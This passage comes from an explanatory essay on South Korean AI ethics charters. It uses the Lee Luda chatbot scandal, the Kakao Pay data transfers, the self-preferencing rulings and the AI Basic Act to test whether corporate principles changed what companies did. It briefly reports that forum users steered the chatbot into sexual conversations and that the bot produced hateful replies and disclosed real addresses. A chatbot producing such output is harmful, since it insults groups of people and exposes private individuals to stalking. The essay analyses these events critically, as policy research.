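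Park Kyuhong is sympathetic to the companies. They often don't know what they will build with data when they collect it, and asking everyone again later is difficult, so they write vague clauses. He also argues that finding every personal detail in a mass of free text is very hard in practice, and that the law should not punish a company that misses some without intent or gross negligence. He wanted legislators to define when companies may fairly use such data. The National Assembly has since moved in that direction with an amendment, described in PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026).

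This argument is reasonable for companies that try and fall short, but it does little to defend Scatter Lab, which had not tried to remove the details from its training data, according to the PIPC. The company could also have asked for consent without much difficulty, by using its app to describe the planned chatbot and invite users to agree or refuse. Many users would presumably have refused, though, and their partners would still have had no say.

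### Why the research exemption failed

Scatter Lab might have avoided the need for consent. A 2020 amendment to PIPA lets companies process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest, as Kim Hyun-kyung explains in a Korean article on the provision. The research need not be academic. Park Kyuhong reads the exemption as covering the development of new services, which would include much of what an AI company does.

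According to Park and colleagues, the PIPC refused Scatter Lab the exemption for two reasons. The first was that the company had not pseudonymised the chats enough, which ruled out the exemption both for training the model and for running the response database. The second was that picking out whole sentences people had written and broadcasting them through a chatbot was not scientific research.

The second reason applies to the response database, and better pseudonymisation would not have overcome it. But a company that had properly pseudonymised its data before training a model on it might well have qualified for the exemption, so the decision did not exclude commercial AI developers in general.

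### The users' lawsuit

Users began preparing a lawsuit in January 2021, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent, and it rejected the claims that the data was sufficiently pseudonymised and that the training counted as scientific research.

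The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person. Even the lowest award was more than 500 times the PIPC's penalty per user. If all 600,000 users had received that amount, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, but only those who sued were entitled to anything. For a company with many users, such a lawsuit could be a much greater threat than the regulator's penalty was.

Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July. Hogan Lovells also lists the judgment as under appeal, and no ruling on the appeal has been found.

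### Scatter Lab's own principles and Luda 2.0

Early in 2022, a year after the suspension, Scatter Lab published its own ethics principles, along with a new privacy policy and rules for dealing with abusive users. In August, it replaced the principles with an "AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist", which it wrote with a government-funded research institute, academics, lawyers and civic organisations. The checklist follows the ten requirements of the 2020 national standards and discusses where the first Lee Luda had failed.

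Oh, who translated the checklist and examined it line by line, criticizes its treatment of gender. The checklist opens with messages from users who missed Lee Luda and calls the bot a "precious friend", but has only one sentence on the sexual harassment controversy, in which Scatter Lab says that it has considered the issue seriously. The company offers technical remedies for data and abuse but does not reconsider the persona, which Oh regards as the core of the problem. A different persona would not have made the private messages any safer, but it might have attracted less of the sexual abuse that started the scandal.

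The technical changes were more substantial. During beta tests in 2022, Scatter Lab introduced a model to detect abuse and a system of penalties for abusive users. By its own measurement, an average of 99.78% of the beta version's replies were non-toxic, but people testing a beta may behave better than forum users trying to break the bot. At that rate, the first Lee Luda, which had some 80 million conversations within days of its launch, would still have given about 176,000 toxic replies, counting one reply per conversation.

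Scatter Lab launched Luda 2.0 in October 2022 with a generative model. The chatbot composes its answers and no longer draws every reply from a store of real women's messages, though it can still reproduce text it has memorised. Park and colleagues think this design is more likely to qualify for the research exemption. But Scatter Lab gave up the main advantage of retrieval, a fixed stock of answers that it could, at least in theory, have checked in advance.

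## Did the charters change what companies did?

After 2021, Korea's large technology companies set up committees, checklists and reviews to apply their principles. There is little public evidence that these measures changed any product. When regulators acted against Naver and two Kakao affiliates, they relied on ordinary law, and nobody is known to have invoked a charter.

### Lee Luda under the three charters

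The charters did not apply to Scatter Lab, but its chatbot, Lee Luda, is a good test of what they would have required of Kakao, Samsung or Naver if one of them had released it in early 2021 with the same data and replies.

Kakao would probably not have broken its rule on discrimination by releasing Scatter Lab's chatbot. The rule covered only "intentional" social discrimination, and Scatter Lab had tried to filter out offensive language. Scatter Lab was slow to suspend the bot, but the delay does not show that it intended to discriminate.

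The lack of a privacy clause in Kakao's charter would have had a limited effect. Kakao had promised to handle training data on the basis of "social ethics", and most people would think it unethical to use a couple's messages when only one of them had uploaded the chat. Kakao could still have argued, as Scatter Lab did, that its users had agreed. A privacy clause would not have resolved that argument, because it would have established that privacy mattered without specifying what consent required.

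Two less obvious clauses apply better to the Lee Luda case. Kakao had promised to manage its algorithms so that nobody could arbitrarily influence them, and forum users did influence Lee Luda this way when they steered it into sexual conversations. The clearest breach would have been of the 2020 clause on protecting children and young people from the design stage onwards, because most of Lee Luda's users were teenagers and Scatter Lab had set no age limit.

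Samsung's 2019 announcement is too brief to apply. One can call the replies unfair and the use of the chats opaque, but Samsung had not defined fairness or transparency. Its undated web page has fuller commitments that would cover both problems, if Samsung had made them by then.

Naver's principles, published five weeks after the suspension of Scatter Lab's chatbot, cover the case best. Had Naver run the bot, its reply about lesbians would have fallen short of the diversity principle, which applies regardless of intent, although Naver promised only to try. Naver would also have broken its promise to protect privacy beyond what the law requires, since Scatter Lab did not even comply with the law. The safety principle concerns physical harm, so it would not have covered the bot's insults. It might have covered the real addresses the bot gave out, because a stalker could have used them.

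A charter could have added the most protection against the hateful remarks, which PIPA did not cover. Among the texts with a firm date, only Naver's clearly applies to such remarks, but Naver had given the people insulted no way to complain.

### The argument over self-regulation

Several speakers at Naver's launch webinar in February 2021 preferred self-regulation to new rules. ETNews reported that Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, thought the fundamental solution was for industries to write and apply their own principles, rather than for the government to tighten regulation. Lee also wanted continuing education so that developers would follow the principles voluntarily. Kim Jae-hwan of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, an industry body, wanted companies and users to keep discussing improvements instead of seeing AI only negatively. Yong Lim expected start-ups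 to copy the leading companies after those companies had learned from trial and error.

Lim's prediction is the easiest to check, and the evidence for it is weak. Scatter Lab published principles a year later, but the Personal Information Protection Commission had penalised it by then. The company's later checklist followed the government's 2020 national standards, not Naver's charter.

In a joint declaration in May 2021, 120 civic groups demanded instead that the government and the National Assembly adopt AI policies and laws to guarantee human rights, safety and democracy. Park and colleagues write that such initiatives came partly from critical views of the government's AI policy. The Lee Luda case supported the groups' position, because it took a law to penalise Scatter Lab and that law did not cover the bot's remarks.

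Doubts about company principles predated the scandal. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines, none of them Korean, asked whether such documents affect decisions in AI development, and answered "No, most often not." Hagendorff argued that companies like ethics partly because its means of enforcement, such as a loss of reputation, are weak. By publishing principles, a company can suggest to legislators that no law is necessary and calm its critics while continuing as before. Hagendorff's example was the Partnership on AI, the consortium that Samsung had joined in 2018.

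This argument is theoretical, as Hagendorff acknowledges, and does not measure what companies did. The part about legislators does not fit Korea's first charters well, because parliament was not considering strict rules at the time, but it became more relevant in 2021. A bill introduced that July required developers only to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy, with no sanctions. A second bill, in November, would have imposed duties on companies that develop or operate "high-risk" AI and given users rights. A third bill, in 2022, kept the high-risk category but limited operators' duties to notification. The charters may have made the softer approach easier to defend, but Park and colleagues attribute the caution mainly to the government's long-standing fear of holding back the technology.

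Park and colleagues describe the chatbot Lee Luda as a "clarion call" that prompted companies large and small to re-evaluate their practices. It cannot have prompted Naver to write its principles, because Naver had a full draft in November 2020, before the bot's launch. The scandal may have affected how Naver presented the text and how seriously it took the next steps. The timing of other companies' later measures fits Park and colleagues' account. But companies abroad were also moving from principles to procedures, so Korean companies would probably have taken some of these measures anyway.

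### What the companies built

SK Telecom, Korea's leading mobile carrier, announced seven values for human-centred AI in May 2021. Park and colleagues report that the company then wrote a checklist for applying them throughout a product's life, and announced an AI governance system in January 2024.

LG followed in August 2022 with five principles: humanity, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency. In LG AI Research's *LG Presents ‘AI Ethics Principles’ for Trustworthy AI Research*, the company promises to avoid unfair discrimination "based on individual characteristics". LG set up a task force to train staff and examine ethical problems in research, and planned a working group with ten subsidiaries. But it did not want to restrict the autonomy of research, and it did not explain what the task force could do about a project that broke the principles.

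Kakao has revised its rules most often. An advisory committee of outside lawyers and academics wrote its privacy clause of May 2022. That July, Kakao created a group-wide technology ethics committee, whose members included the chief technology officers of Kakao Pay, its payments company, and Kakao Mobility, which runs its taxi app. The group adopted nine principles for responsible AI in March 2023 and added a tenth in late 2024.

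Kakao's *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), its annual report on technology ethics, contains all ten principles. The group's rule on discrimination no longer includes the word "intentional", and it lists gender, race, origin and religion as examples. In the new tenth principle, on "user agency", Kakao says it will try to prevent people from relying on AI so much that they lose their autonomy, and to prevent uses that threaten their physical, mental or social safety. Both changes would have made the rules more useful in a case like Lee Luda. Kakao still explains its AI only as far as doing so does not harm its competitiveness.

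Kakao's committee at first helped affiliates share information and agree on a direction. In April 2024 Kakao replaced it with a subcommittee that sets common policy for ten companies. Before an affiliate launches an AI service, it must now complete a checklist, have its lawyers review it and obtain its chief executive's signature. The signature should make it harder for executives to claim later that they didn't know about a risk. But each affiliate assesses itself and sends the form to the subcommittee to keep on file. Kakao added a checklist on protecting children and young people in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'... Develops Youth Protection Checklist* (2025).

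Naver has used a less formal procedure, CHEC (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations), since 2022. Naver describes it as a conversation between its AI policy team and the people building a service, lasting from the first plans until after the launch, rather than a one-sided inspection. This could catch problems while they are still easy to fix, and developers may be more open with an adviser than with an inspector. Naver does not say whether the team can stop a launch.

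In December 2022, Naver and SAPI published case studies of how the principles applied to Naver's services. One is CLOVA CareCall, which phones older people living alone, asks about their meals and sleep, and alerts local officials if something seems wrong. To train it, the team wrote about 300 sample conversations, had a language model generate some 30,000 more, and then added some real human conversations. Naver points out that generated data carries less risk to privacy than real conversations, the only kind Scatter Lab had used. Naver also gave CareCall no fixed age or gender.

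Naver had a harder decision about telling users that CareCall is a machine. Officials explain this when someone signs up, and CareCall mentions it in conversation, but Naver decided against a reminder on every call because it might spoil the comfort people took from the service. The decision follows the charter's principle of balancing explanation with convenience, but it is debatable because a lonely person could become attached to CareCall without keeping in mind that it is a machine.

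The other case is a search service in which children can ask animated dinosaurs questions. Naver shortened the tyrannosaurus's long explanation of why its arms are small to "It was to reduce my weight."

These examples show that Naver's staff thought about the principles, but not that the principles changed much. For example, Naver presents separate consent for sensitive health data as one of CareCall's safeguards, but PIPA already requires it. Naver also found no principle that either service had failed to meet. CareCall is not a test of CHEC either, because Naver introduced CHEC in November 2022, six months after CareCall's official launch, according to Futurium's *AI for people*, a text about Naver on a European Commission website.

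Samsung describes a more centralised system on a web page last updated in June 2026. An AI Governance Council of research, strategy and compliance staff oversees development and refers important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Employees use a checklist to check data for bias, and a "red team" tries to make AI systems misbehave so that Samsung can fix any weaknesses it finds.

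Outsiders can only partly check whether the charters changed what companies did. They can read the principles, compare versions and see who sat on Kakao's first committee. The Korea Standards Association has also certified the AI management system of Samsung's home-appliance business. But the public cannot see Kakao's completed checklists, Naver's CHEC advice or the Samsung council's decisions, and neither Naver nor Samsung names a product that its review delayed or stopped. Kakao reports that it deleted 94.7% fewer user-reported news comments in 2023 than in late 2020, when it introduced an AI filter, but deletions would also fall if fewer people commented.

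### Kakao Pay and the limits of internal review

In January 2021, soon after Lee Luda's suspension, users complained when they discovered that Kakao's map app made their lists of saved places public by default. Kakao changed the setting. Its charter had no privacy clause at the time.

In a much larger case, PIPC (2025) found that Kakao Pay had sent personal data to Alipay, a payment company based in Singapore, without proper consent. Alipay used the data to build a model for Apple that scored how likely each customer was to have enough money for App Store purchases. Kakao Pay sent data on its users three times between April and July 2018, starting within three months of Kakao's charter, and then every day from June 2019 to May 2024. The data covered about 40 million people in all. Most had no connection with the scores, since less than 20% of the users who had registered Kakao Pay as a payment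 method had Apple devices.

The PIPC imposed a penalty of 5.97 billion won on Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. The penalty came to about 150 won per user, slightly less than Scatter Lab's. Kakao Pay sued, but the Seoul Administrative Court ruled against it on 11 June 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports the court's finding that users had agreed to identity checks and billing but had not clearly consented to the transfer or the scoring. Scatter Lab had made a similar mistake by treating agreement to one service as permission for another.

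The transfers of customers' data continued despite Kakao's new safeguards, for two years after the privacy clause and for 22 months after Kakao Pay's chief technology officer joined the group committee. Press reports prompted the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) to investigate. Perhaps the committee never considered the transfers because they looked like part of a payment arrangement and another company had built the model. If so, its idea of AI ethics was too narrow to include the use of customers' data to train another company's system.

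The PIPC based its decision on PIPA and did not mention Kakao's charter in its announcement. The court's reported reasoning concerns only the law on consent. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* treats the Scatter Lab case as confirmation that PIPA applies to AI training data, and the order to destroy the model as a stronger remedy; the charters contain no comparable remedy.

### Shopping results and taxi calls

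The other major cases concern whether Naver and Kakao used algorithms to favour their own businesses. In 2020, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, decided that Naver had manipulated its shopping search and fined it 26.6 billion won. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Cursory Overview of Self-Preferencing in Korea*, the authority found that Naver had given preference to sellers on its own marketplace, Smart Store.

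The Seoul High Court upheld the decision in December 2022, but the Supreme Court overturned that judgment in October 2025 and sent the case back. In an account on IFLR1000, Naver's lawyers call the Supreme Court's ruling the first to apply established competition principles to online platforms that favour their own services. *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand* (Lee, 2026) reports that new hearings began at the High Court on 30 April 2026. No later ruling is known.

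The authority judged Naver's conduct before the company's AI principles existed, so that conduct could not have broken them. The principles would also be difficult to apply to it, because Naver promises not to discriminate unjustly and says it wants many businesses to reach customers, but does not promise to rank its own sellers and their rivals by the same rules.

Kakao's charter predates the conduct alleged against Kakao Mobility. In February 2023 the competition authority found that the company had secretly favoured drivers in its own taxi franchise since 2019, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility's 'Secret Preferential Treatment'*. If that finding is right, the favouritism was deliberate, so the word "intentional" in Kakao's discrimination clause would not have excused it. But the clause is about *social* discrimination, which probably means discrimination against groups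 such as women or disabled people, not against independent taxi drivers.

Kakao Mobility replied that it considered drivers' acceptance rates so that passengers could find a taxi more easily. It also called the algorithm an important trade secret, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility "Regret Fair Trade Commission's 'Call Steering' Judgment... Plans Administrative Lawsuit"*. Kakao's charter had allowed for such secrecy from the start. Yet Kakao says that Kakao Mobility published an explanation of its dispatch system in 2022, so the company could evidently explain a good deal and stay in business.

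The Seoul High Court cancelled the authority's order and 27.1 billion won fine against Kakao Mobility on 22 May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. The authority appealed. Etoday's *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서* (2026) ("The bill that remains even if a fine is cancelled") reports that the case was still before the Supreme Court at the end of November 2026, and that a separate case, over blocking calls to rival franchises' taxis, was before the High Court. It is therefore too early to treat the allegations against Naver or Kakao Mobility as established.

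A corporate lawyer told Etoday that the case had already badly damaged Kakao Mobility's reputation, whatever the courts decide. Hagendorff may therefore have underestimated how much a bad reputation can harm a company, though here the damage came from the competition authority's sanctions rather than from a broken promise in a charter.

### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must now tell users in advance when a service relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Providers of high-impact systems must also manage the risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than a third of what Scatter Lab had to pay under PIPA. The government has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

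Self-regulation still has a place in the law. Article 27 allows the government to issue official AI ethics principles, and Article 28 allows but does not require companies to set up ethics committees to follow them. The government began drafting the principles in March 2026 and has not yet finalised them. The Act requires the principles to address harm to mental health as well as to life and body, which is broader than the physical safety standard Naver adopted in 2021.
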